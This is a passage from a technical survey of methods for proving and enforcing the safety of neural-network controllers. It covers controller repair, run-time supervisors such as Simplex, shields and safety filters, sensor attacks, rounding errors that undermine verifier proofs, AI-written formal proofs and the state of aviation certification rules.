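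The loss in performance can be small. In spacecraft docking, three circuit controllers earned 1 to 3 per cent less reward after repair than the competition's tanh network. ReachECO certified all three from a larger starting region than the competition's until they docked, which took more than 850 steps. Repair changed no cells in one controller, 5 in another and 3,309 in the third. This does not solve the competition's benchmark, because the tanh network it uses remains unverified.

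That restriction is the main disadvantage, because an engineer with an ordinary ReLU or tanh network would have to train a new controller before using this method. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Even this four-variable problem had more than 330 million cells, since the 3,309 changed cells were less than 0.001 per cent of the total. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. Long searches can also be slow when nobody knows the lost states in advance.

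The proofs also assume that the controller identifies the correct cell, but sensor error can make it choose the wrong one. In the small example, a repair would make the controller push back between 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose that in the neighbouring cell, from 0.3 to 0.4, the controller can safely do nothing. If the state is 0.42 and the sensor reads 0.39, the controller does nothing and the state moves to 0.504, from which no later action can keep it safe. A proof that covers sensor error would have to account for the action of every cell that the reading could fall in, which makes the computed sets larger and a repair harder to find.

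## Guarding the controller while it runs

Some networks are too large to verify, and others keep failing after repair. In either case, an engineer can leave the network unverified, prove a small supervisor safe, and let the supervisor override the network during operation. This is called run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes it as an alternative or a supplement to design-time assurance, which assesses every component before an aircraft flies.

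### Simplex, shields and safety filters

In the Simplex arrangement, a monitor switches between a learned controller and a simple, trusted backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating control software while it ran. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the arrangement with three nested sets. The safe set contains all states that the specification allows. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

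In the one-number example with the actuator limit of 0.1, suppose the backup pushes towards zero as hard as it can. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and the recoverable set is the invariant set |x| ≤ 0.5 found earlier. The network might push outwards by 0.1 at any step, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before 1.2|x| + 0.1 exceeds 0.5, which makes the trigger set |x| ≤ 0.333. A monitor that waited until |x| was close to 1 would switch too late, because the backup cannot bring x back towards zero once |x| exceeds 0.5.

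Simplex therefore requires offline proofs that the backup keeps the plant in the recoverable set and that no action can take the plant from the trigger set out of the recoverable set in one step. At run time, the monitor only checks whether the state is in the trigger set. Neither proof involves the network, so both remain valid when engineers retrain or replace it.

A shield also checks the network's proposed action at every step. Engineers compute offline which actions in each state keep the plant in an invariant set, and the shield replaces any action that is not on this list. The control envelopes that Teuber and colleagues used in their proofs could serve as such lists.

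A safety filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. It needs a control barrier function h, which engineers must prove valid offline. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, in which a small optimisation at every step finds the action closest to the proposed one for which h(next state) ≥ λh(x). The table compares the three methods in the example, using h = 0.5 − |x| and λ = 0 for the filter.

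| State | Network's action | Simplex | Shield | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

In the second row, Simplex overrides a harmless action because its monitor considers only the state.

The filter's optimisation can also have no solution. With h = 1 − |x|, for example, a state of 0.95 requires a push of −0.14, which the actuator cannot deliver. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that its barrier filter often had no solution near the safety boundary and performed worse than Simplex.

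Some shields are themselves learned. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield in which one trained model detects dangerous states and another acts in them. The reported defence success rates across 20 simulated controllers range from 82.6 to 100 per cent. These rates come from tests rather than a proof, so a shield of this kind does not replace verification.

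### A supervisor on an F-16

Computing a large invariant set for an aircraft in advance is difficult. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, need only a small one, together with a backup manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft inside it. Their manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. At every step, the computer simulates this turn from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin m along the way, including the margin by which the turn ends in the small set. It then blends the two commands:

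command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup's command, with w = e^(−βm).

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to act. The pilot has almost full control when m is large and none when m reaches zero.

The system was tested in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with 14 test points over five flights. It supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and never crossed the boundary of its permitted airspace. Since the guarantee does not depend on where the commands come from, it would also apply to a neural network.

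The system was meant to keep the load on the pilot within 4 g, but the load exceeded this limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators are more complicated than the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the supervisor began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. The proof covers a simplified model with eight state variables and no wind.

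### What the supervisor needs to know

All these supervisors depend on the measured state, so sensor error can make their decisions wrong, just as it can the network's. If the true state in the example is 0.45 but the sensor reads 0.40, a shield allows the network to apply no control, and the plant moves to 0.54, outside the recoverable set.

The remedy is to check every state that fits the reading. If the sensor reads 0.4 and is accurate to within 0.05, the true state could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the filter has to apply a push of −0.04 or lower. This works for errors up to 0.416. With an error bound of 0.45 and a reading of 0.05, the state could be as high as 0.5 or as low as −0.4. A state of 0.5 requires a push of −0.1, but at −0.4 any push below −0.02 is unsafe, so no action is safe for both.

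**Interval observers** compute bounds on the state even when some variables have no sensor. They run two copies of the plant model, one for the upper bound and one for the lower, and correct both with each measurement. In the example, with a reading y accurate to within D and a correction gain L, the bounds are

upper(t+1) = (1.2 − L) upper(t) + L y(t) + u(t) + LD

lower(t+1) = (1.2 − L) lower(t) + L y(t) + u(t) − LD.

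At each step, the gap between the bounds is multiplied by 1.2 − L, then increases by 2LD. With L = 0.7 and D = 0.05, a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.07, then 0.605, and eventually approaches 0.14. If L were above 1.2, the multiplier would be negative and the true state could fall outside the bounds. If L were 0.2 or less, the bounds would be correct but would never tighten. A direct reading of x gives a smaller gap, 0.1, so the observer is useful mainly for variables without a sensor, such as a car's acceleration.

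*Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) presents such an observer for systems that contain a neural network. Offline verifiers were too slow for this, so Xiang bounded the network's output with a form of interval arithmetic. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan et al., 2024) also accounts for disturbances and sensor noise, and bounds the network's output with mixed-integer programming.

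In a cruise control simulation with 0.1-second steps, this took an average of 0.006 seconds per step. The tighter bounds revealed an actuator fault that interval arithmetic missed. But the controller had only 10 neurons per hidden layer, and the assumed noise was only 0.001, or one millimetre for distances. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work as well with ordinary networks and sensors.

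### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, extend this idea to systems in which a neural network estimates the state from images or other readings. An attacker may change each reading by up to ε. Offline, the method needs a Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which is zero or more wherever some action can keep the plant safe, and a bound on the estimator's error for unaltered readings. At every step, the program then does the following:

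1. Use the network verifier CROWN to bound the estimates for all readings within ε of the one received.
2. Widen these bounds by the estimator's own error, which gives a box that contains the true state.
3. Let the controller's action through if the value stays at or above zero for every state in the box and every permitted disturbance.
4. Otherwise, choose the action with the highest worst-case value.

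The plant can stay safe even if part of the box lies outside the recoverable set. Suppose the box in the one-number example runs from 0.2 to 0.6. No push can keep the plant safe if its state is 0.6, but the filter has so far kept the true state at or below 0.5. A full push of −0.1 is safe for every state in the box up to 0.5.

The proof applies only if every state in the box that needs a correction needs it in the same direction, so it does not cover a box from −0.4 to 0.5. The program has to check this condition while the system runs, because the size of the box depends on the reading. The theorem also covers only a single control input, although some systems with several inputs can be split into parts with one input each.

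Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN in three simulations.

| Task | Largest change to a reading | Result with GUARDIAN | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing by camera | 0.021 per pixel | stayed on the runway | 0.032 s |
| Navigating by distances to four landmarks | 0.05 | all runs shown were safe | 0.0042 s |
| One-variable system | 0.1 and 0.2 | safe at both levels | not reported |

The taxiing task uses 8 × 16 pixel images and the same runway limits as the earlier studies. Without a filter, the attack drove the aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the box extended past the runway's edge for about three metres of travel, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 other paths consistent with the same readings, and all stayed on the runway. These paths all come from one attacked run, so they do not show how the filter performs on other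 runs.

In the landmark task, an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter, which treats the estimated state as the true state, did not keep the vehicle within its 10 × 10 metre area. GUARDIAN kept it inside in 20 runs for each of two landmark layouts. The attack caused larger errors where the landmarks gave poor information about one direction, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the boundary there.

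GUARDIAN was compared with three barrier-function filters designed for uncertain states on the one-variable task. At 0.1, two were safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third broke the limit. At 0.2, none of the three worked reliably, and one repeatedly failed to solve its optimisation problem.

The taxiing computation took about a third of the 0.1-second control period on a desktop computer, but the theorem assumes that the action takes effect immediately. Larger images would take longer to process. The value function also still has to be computed on a grid, which limits the number of state variables.

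### When an attacker controls some sensors

GUARDIAN limits the change to each reading, but a spoofed GPS receiver can be wrong by any amount. A guarantee then needs a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree, nobody can tell which one is wrong, but if there are three and only one is false, it is the one that disagrees with the other two.

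Al-Eryani's result generalises this to linear plants. Suppose the attacker controls up to q measurement channels and the others have no noise. A monitor that switches only after the state has left the trigger set can guarantee safety if, whichever 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine the state. This condition is also necessary if the learned controller can drive the plant into the states that the attack hides.

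The channels only need to determine the part of the state that matters for safety. In a model of a six-cell mobile network where safety depended only on the total load, this relaxed requirement raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from one to three. If channels that the attacker cannot reach determine the state by themselves, the monitor can tolerate all the others being false.

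Measurement noise changes the conclusion. With bounded noise, a monitor can consider every state consistent with the readings and switch whenever any of them lies outside the trigger set. It then never switches too late, even if the condition on 2q channels fails. What it may lose is the ability to leave the learned controller alone. If the trigger is τ, the controller is guaranteed to run undisturbed up to a smaller limit τ₀ only when

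γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀),

where v bounds the noise over the observation period and γ measures how clearly the remaining channels show a change in the safety-relevant state. In the one-number example with one honest sensor, γ is 1. With v = 0.05 and a trigger of 0.333, the network runs undisturbed only up to |x| = 0.233. If the noise has no bound, as with a normal distribution, safety holds only with a stated probability.

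An attacker can still force a switch by driving the state to the trigger. Switching in time is also not enough if the backup's action depends on the exact state. In the earlier case where x could be either 0.5 or −0.4, the monitor would switch correctly, but the backup could not determine which way to push.

Tan and colleagues tested a filter for such situations on a real quadrotor. The filter finds every group of sensors whose recent readings fit the plant model and the noise bound, then looks for an action that is safe for all the resulting states. If there is none, it commands the drone to stop. The drone had to stay in a 6 × 6 metre square while the team falsified one of two position readings. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in three of four attacks. The new filter brought the drone back and kept it inside, though in one case the drone stayed unnecessarily far from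 one edge. Both readings were copies of the same estimate, one altered in software, so the test did not include the disagreements that occur between independent sensors.

### What a supervisor costs

An offline proof about the network shows that it needs no overriding, whereas a supervised system can be safe even if the backup is in control most of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions a variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes some information to the learned controller to reduce unnecessary switches.

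Overrides can also disturb a controller that learns during flight. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone controller that adjusts to correct the effect of an override as if it were the controller's own error. Its parameters then grow until they reach their limits, which can make the aircraft less stable. Including the override in the controller's reference model prevents this.

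Delay shrinks the region in which the network may act. If the switch in the one-number example takes effect one step late, the trigger set shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.333 to |x| ≤ 0.194, because the network could push outwards twice. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor that considered every possible state kept the largest deviation to 0.58, within the limit of 1. The deviation reached 18.5 when the same monitor used the state from the start of its observation period without projecting it forward to the present.

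Finally, the guarantee holds only if the backup can keep the system safe. When Al-Eryani added extra load to a simulated mobile network, the system stayed safe with 2 additional sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor had correct information and switched properly, but the backup could not handle the load. The right backup also depends on the vehicle. A quadrotor can stop in mid-air, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and needs enough free airspace to turn.

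## Ways a proof can be wrong or describe the wrong system

The proofs and supervisors described so far treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the onboard processor rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function.

### Rounding

Most processors use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. The order of additions inside a network can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

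Verifiers compute in floating point, and one that rounds a bound the wrong way can report a false proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) presented a search that finds inputs to an already trained network that break a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

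Careful tools round every bound outwards, so the bounds are valid for the network in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such bounds can still exclude the network's output on a real processor. In an image classifier, they hid a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect after rounding, and then subtracts that number. Added from left to right, the sum is 512. If the processor starts with the large number, every 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0, which makes the network give wrong answers. A verifier that adds from left to right computes a range around 512 that excludes 0.

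With an easier version of this trick, the classifier got 98.11 per cent of test images right when a graphics processor handled them ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same processor handled them one by one. All ten verifier set-ups in the study detected that version but missed the one with 512 ones, although none of the tested environments triggered it. They also missed a network that misbehaved only when run at a different precision from the verifier's.

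These networks were sabotaged, so the results matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust. In a controller that has not been tampered with and has a continuous output, rounding acts like a tiny error in the action. In the one-number example, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t), x stays between -1 and 1 as long as the error in the action is at most 0.8, and 32-bit rounding changes the action by less than a millionth.

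Rounding errors can change the action of a controller that chooses from a list, even if nobody designed it to fool the verifier. If two ACAS Xu advisories have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can switch the output from "clear of conflict" to an instruction to turn. A proof can cover this by checking what happens after every advisory whose score is within the rounding error of the best.

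Szász and colleagues offer only a partial remedy. They show that interval bounds are valid for a deterministic processor if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the processor. When the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would have to find the worst one, which they suspect is NP-hard.

### Quantisation

Small embedded processors often use fixed-point numbers, which are multiples of a fixed step such as 1/256. The rounding error of each operation has a known limit, and additions give the same result in any order unless a number overflows. But the errors are much larger than in floating point, so a proof that leaves no margin for them can fail.

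In the one-number example with an actuator limit of 0.1, the interval [−0.5, 0.5] is invariant. It is no longer invariant if the control software applies the limit itself and stores it as 25/256, or about 0.0977, the nearest multiple of 1/256 below 0.1. At x = 0.5, the plant drifts outwards by 0.1, slightly more than the controller now pushes back. From there, the state passes 1 at step 21. The proof holds again for starting states with |x| ≤ 0.488.

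*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) presents a tool called Nexus, which first runs a reachability analysis in which the controller's output may be wrong by a chosen amount. If the loop is safe, a second program generates fixed-point code whose error provably stays below that amount. Of 12 benchmarks, Nexus produced safe implementations for 7 with an allowed error of 0.001 and for 8 with 0.00001. The smaller allowance makes the safety proof easier but requires more digits, and therefore more hardware.

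### Bugs in the verifier

A "falsified" verdict is easy to check, because anyone can run the counterexample. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the open-loop competition, do this routinely. Kaulen and colleagues ignored the outputs the tools reported and recomputed them from the inputs using onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks.

A "verified" verdict comes with nothing to run. One way to test a verifier is to give it a problem whose answer is known because someone planted a counterexample. In the one-number system, three extra ReLU neurons can add a spike to the controller:

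20,000 × (ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.7001) + ReLU(x − 0.7002))

The spike is zero outside the interval from 0.7 to 0.7002 and reaches 2 in the middle, where the next state is 2.14. A random starting state in [−1, 1] has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the interval, and a gradient search that starts outside it can't detect the spike, because the spike doesn't affect the gradient there. Any tool that reports this controller as safe is either faulty or set up incorrectly. An engineer can add a similar spike to their own controller and rerun the whole chain of tools, which tests the file conversions and scripts as well as the verifier.

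In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT and CORA reported false proofs for planted counterexamples. Rounding may be part of the cause, since the proofs counted as false only under the tolerant scoring.

Numerical errors in a verifier's optimiser can also make a proof wrong. Szász and colleagues reran an attack by Zombori and colleagues that causes such errors. It fooled three of the eight verifier set-ups on which it ran. All three use mixed-integer programming or a similar optimiser, and the attack fooled none of the set-ups that rely on bound propagation alone.

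### Proofs that someone else can check

A verifier can also write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. For linear constraints, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Suppose a tool claims that the next state in the original one-number example never exceeds 0.25. It splits the range at zero. For x from 0 to 1, the next state is 0.2x, so a violation would need

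0.2x > 0.25 and x ≤ 1.

The certificate for this half is the multiplier 0.2. Multiplying the second inequality by it gives 0.2x ≤ 0.2, which contradicts the first. For x from −1 to 0, the next state is never positive, and a similar multiplier works. The checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the two halves cover the whole range. It can use exact fractions, so there is no rounding error.

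Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On ACAS Xu networks, Marabou almost always produced a certificate, with little extra computing time. But the certificate needs an entry for every case in the search, so a proof that splits the problem into a million parts has a million contradictions to check.

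The checker could contain bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in a language with its own theorem prover and proved it correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025).

A Lyapunov or barrier function is less convenient evidence because checking it still requires a network verifier, although a second team can do this without repeating the search that found the function. If the second team uses a different verifier from the first team's, one bug is unlikely to affect both results.

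### Proofs written by AI

Proving a program correct used to take experts years, which is one reason most verifiers have no such proof. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

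Fuzz tests feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems about every input smaller than 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel, a small program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the proofs. The work took a few weeks and, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), a billion lines of Rocq.

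The theorems describe a single-threaded program running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They do not show that a library computes the right answer unless a test contains an assertion about that answer, so a flight controller that always outputs zero could have such a proof.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove a more demanding property, that the messaging protocol Signal keeps its security guarantees in the machine code of its standard implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, another language with a proof-checking kernel, so nobody has to read those lines to trust the result. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the processor's behaviour and the security claims, which is a lot to review but only one line for every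 250 lines of proof.

A verified program can still have bugs in code that its theorems don't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, the tester found no memory errors in the application code. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that both bugs found were outside the code the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

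In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. Keles would replace the phrase "formally verified software" with the names of the properties proved. When a proof took years and other experts reviewed it, readers could assume that its theorem was worth proving, but that assumption is much weaker when an AI model stated and proved the theorem overnight.

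No published project appears to have verified a complete neural network verifier or a neural flight controller in this way. The closest results are small, such as the Imandra checker. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved correct the code of a program that certifies individual classifications, and showed that earlier, unproved versions could give false certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which cites that work, addresses certification for networks that run in floating point. Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier, has no proof that its code is correct.

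Proofs about machine code would suit controllers well because compiled code fixes the precision and the order of most additions. A theorem about that code could close the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited, at least on a simple processor, but it would still need a model of the physical system.

### A racing car and its LiDAR

In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested how a verified design performs in the real world. They trained a dozen networks to steer a small car using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Verification could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan has 1,081.

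They then drove the car in real corridors. Where the surroundings resembled the model, the verification results were a good guide to which controllers drove safely. The problems came from LiDAR faults. The model assumed that every beam returns from the wall it hits, but a shiny surface can deflect a beam, and the sensor then reports open space where there is a wall. Some runs with such faults ended in crashes.

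A bound on sensor noise does not help much when beams are lost, because a lost beam's reading can be wrong by the sensor's entire range. A better model lets a limited number of beams fail completely. With 40 beams and up to five failures, there are 760,099 possible combinations of failed beams at every step. A verifier could cover them all at once by letting every beam read anything from the true distance to the maximum, but this would also include the case in which all 40 fail together, which no controller could handle.

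### Measuring the model error

Conformance testing compares a model with recordings of the real system. Engineers use the model to predict the next state from a measured state and the action that followed, then compare the prediction with the next measurement. They then add a disturbance to the model large enough to cover every difference they found, and repeat the safety proof.

Suppose the state of the real plant in the one-number example grows by a quarter per step instead of a fifth, so that x(t+1) = 1.25x(t) + u(t). With the actuator limit of 0.1, every start with |x| ≤ 0.5 is safe in the old model. In the real plant, only starts with |x| ≤ 0.4 are safe, and a run from 0.45 passes 1 at step 12.

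The gap between model and plant is 0.05x. What the engineers conclude depends on where they record it:

| States in the recordings | Largest gap | Set that the corrected model proves safe | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0.025 | up to 0.375 | yes |
| up to 0.1 | 0.005 | up to 0.475 | no |

The recordings in the second row come from gentle driving near the target, where the model is nearly right. Test runs therefore have to reach the edge of the set that the proof covers, which is also where testing is most dangerous. Sensor noise makes the recordings harder to interpret. If each measurement can be wrong by up to D, noise alone can produce a gap of 2.2D between the model's prediction and the next measurement, because the model multiplies the first measurement's error by 1.2 and the second measurement adds its own. Including that gap as a disturbance is safe but makes the proof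 harder.

Delay is easy to forget, because most models assume that the action takes effect the moment the sensor takes its reading. If the original controller, without the actuator limit, acts one step late, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − x(t−1).

From 0.5, with no action at the first step, the state goes to 0.6, 0.22, −0.34 and −0.62, and keeps oscillating forever. The proof that each step shrinks the offset to a fifth of its previous size is correct, but it assumes the computer takes no time to compute. Conformance testing would expose the error after one step, because the model predicts 0.1 and the sensor shows 0.6.

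A conformance test checks the model only against recorded runs, so passing it does not prove that the model is right. Worn tyres or a cold battery can create a mismatch later. The conformal methods described earlier can attach a probability to the error bound, but only if later runs happen under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

### Hazards that the specification leaves out

Even if every step so far is correct and the system meets its specification, it can still hurt someone, because a verifier checks only what the specification states. For example, a proof that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other does not rule out a collision with a third aircraft or the ground. Engineers can find such gaps by matching each hazard in the risk analysis to the line of the specification that covers it, then examining the hazards that have no matching line.

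A specification can also accidentally rule out every input. In VNN-COMP's file format, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, a specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. If someone swaps two numbers, requiring x to be at least 1 and at most 0.1, no input fits, and every sound tool can "prove" the property for every network.

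Two quick checks catch many such mistakes. The first is asking the tool for any state that satisfies the starting conditions, which fails if the conditions contradict each other. The second is replacing the controller with a bad one. Reversing the sign of the action in the one-number example makes the state grow by a factor of 2.2 per step, so a tool that still reports "verified" must be checking the wrong problem. Substituting a controller that does nothing would also have exposed the weakness of the five-second cruise control requirement.

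### Questions for a reader handed a proof

- Does the theorem describe exact arithmetic or the code that runs on the vehicle, and how much margin is left for rounding?
- Has a second tool or an independent checker confirmed the result?
- Does the same chain of tools reject a controller with a planted fault?
- Which definitions, models and programs must the reader trust without proof, and who has reviewed them?
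- Which recordings support the bound on model error, and do they reach the edge of the set that the proof covers?
- What delays, lost readings and broken sensors does the model allow?
- Would a controller that does nothing pass?
- Which known hazards have no line in the specification?

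## Using a proof as evidence for certification

Researchers call a controller "certified" when a program has proved a theorem about it. But an aviation authority certifies a product, such as an aircraft, only after the manufacturer has shown that the whole product is acceptably safe. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the agency's regulations require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. The evidence includes requirements, records of the development process, tests and analysis. A proof about a neural network would be one item of analysis among many.

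The authority expects more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Aviation has five design assurance levels: A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety.

### Why a trained network fits the usual process badly

The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, assumes that engineers specify what the software must do before they write it. They divide each requirement into smaller ones until they can trace every piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can trace the weights of a trained network to requirements in this way.

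Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. Engineers record how much of the code their tests have run and add tests for the rest. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that a network uses all its neurons on every input, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. The controller with the planted spike from the previous section would pass this check after one test at x = 0, although it fails near x = 0.7001.

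Engineers also list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that this may be impossible for a network, because engineers may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

A closed-loop proof can show that the finished network meets a requirement such as "the aircraft stay 500 feet apart" without explaining any of the weights. But the proof covers only written requirements, while reviewers of ordinary code also look for functions that no requirement calls for.

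### Where the rules stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first and turning it into rules later. Its latest final guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. This is not law, but by 2023 EASA was already applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no networks at levels A or B. Engineers must also have trained the network before use by supervised learning, from examples with known answers. A draft of Issue 3, released for comment (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

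Formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

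In *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. That network controls nothing, so the demonstration provides little evidence about closed-loop control. They also found that the tools still needed to scale better.

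EASA's guidance sets objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover which tools and methods to use to meet them. A manufacturer with a reachability proof would therefore have to reach an agreement with EASA on how much the proof counts as evidence for certification.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the committee's presentation of a 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning, to networks that stay fixed in service, and to level C and below, so engineers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. The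 presentation lists development objectives but does not discuss formal methods. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June to the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

The FAA, by contrast, agrees with the manufacturer on suitable evidence for each project and records the agreement in an "issue paper". It does this because it expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service, but not its existing guidance on how to comply with them. Its roadmap treats formal methods as a research topic, with an assessment of numerical methods planned for the second quarter of 2026. The FAA also planned position papers for early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning, but gave no date for general advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026,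 its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the joint standard focuses on how engineers develop a network, because the agency would rather evaluate the finished network. That preference should favour formal proofs, which apply to the finished network however it was trained.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Networks covered |
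|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | final guidance, March 2024 | those that assist people or work with them |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | draft, June 2026; comments closed in August | adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposal, November 2025; comments closed in March | supervised and unsupervised learning, assisting or working with people |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft; publication planned for 31 December | supervised learning, fixed in service, up to level C |
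| FAA roadmap | published July 2024; a plan, not a rule | project by project |

Many of the controllers researchers verify are trained with reinforcement learning, which none of the final texts covers yet. A network that copies an existing controller or table, as the ACAS Xu networks do, counts as supervised learning. But collision avoidance on a passenger aircraft would probably rate above level C.

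### What authorities have approved

No authority appears to have approved a learned controller for a safety-critical function. In the closest documented case, Collins Aerospace built a small network that only recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence at low risk.

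Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the regulations. The issue paper is an agreement on the method of compliance and does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, mention no formal proof in their account of the evidence.

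The first formal approvals of machine learning in Europe were expected by the end of 2025. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared in September for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, mentions no such approvals.

The FAA's roadmap cites ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, as a case where machine learning has already shaped an aviation standard. But the original ACAS Xu logic is the table of scores, not the networks that researchers verify. Learned controllers have flown on test aircraft such as DARPA's F-16, but a test flight requires far less assurance than passenger service.

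Small drones may offer the first realistic route to approval. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on these drones even for systems that could lead to loss of control. A network that flies such a drone could then fall within the scope of ED-324 if its engineers trained it with supervised learning.

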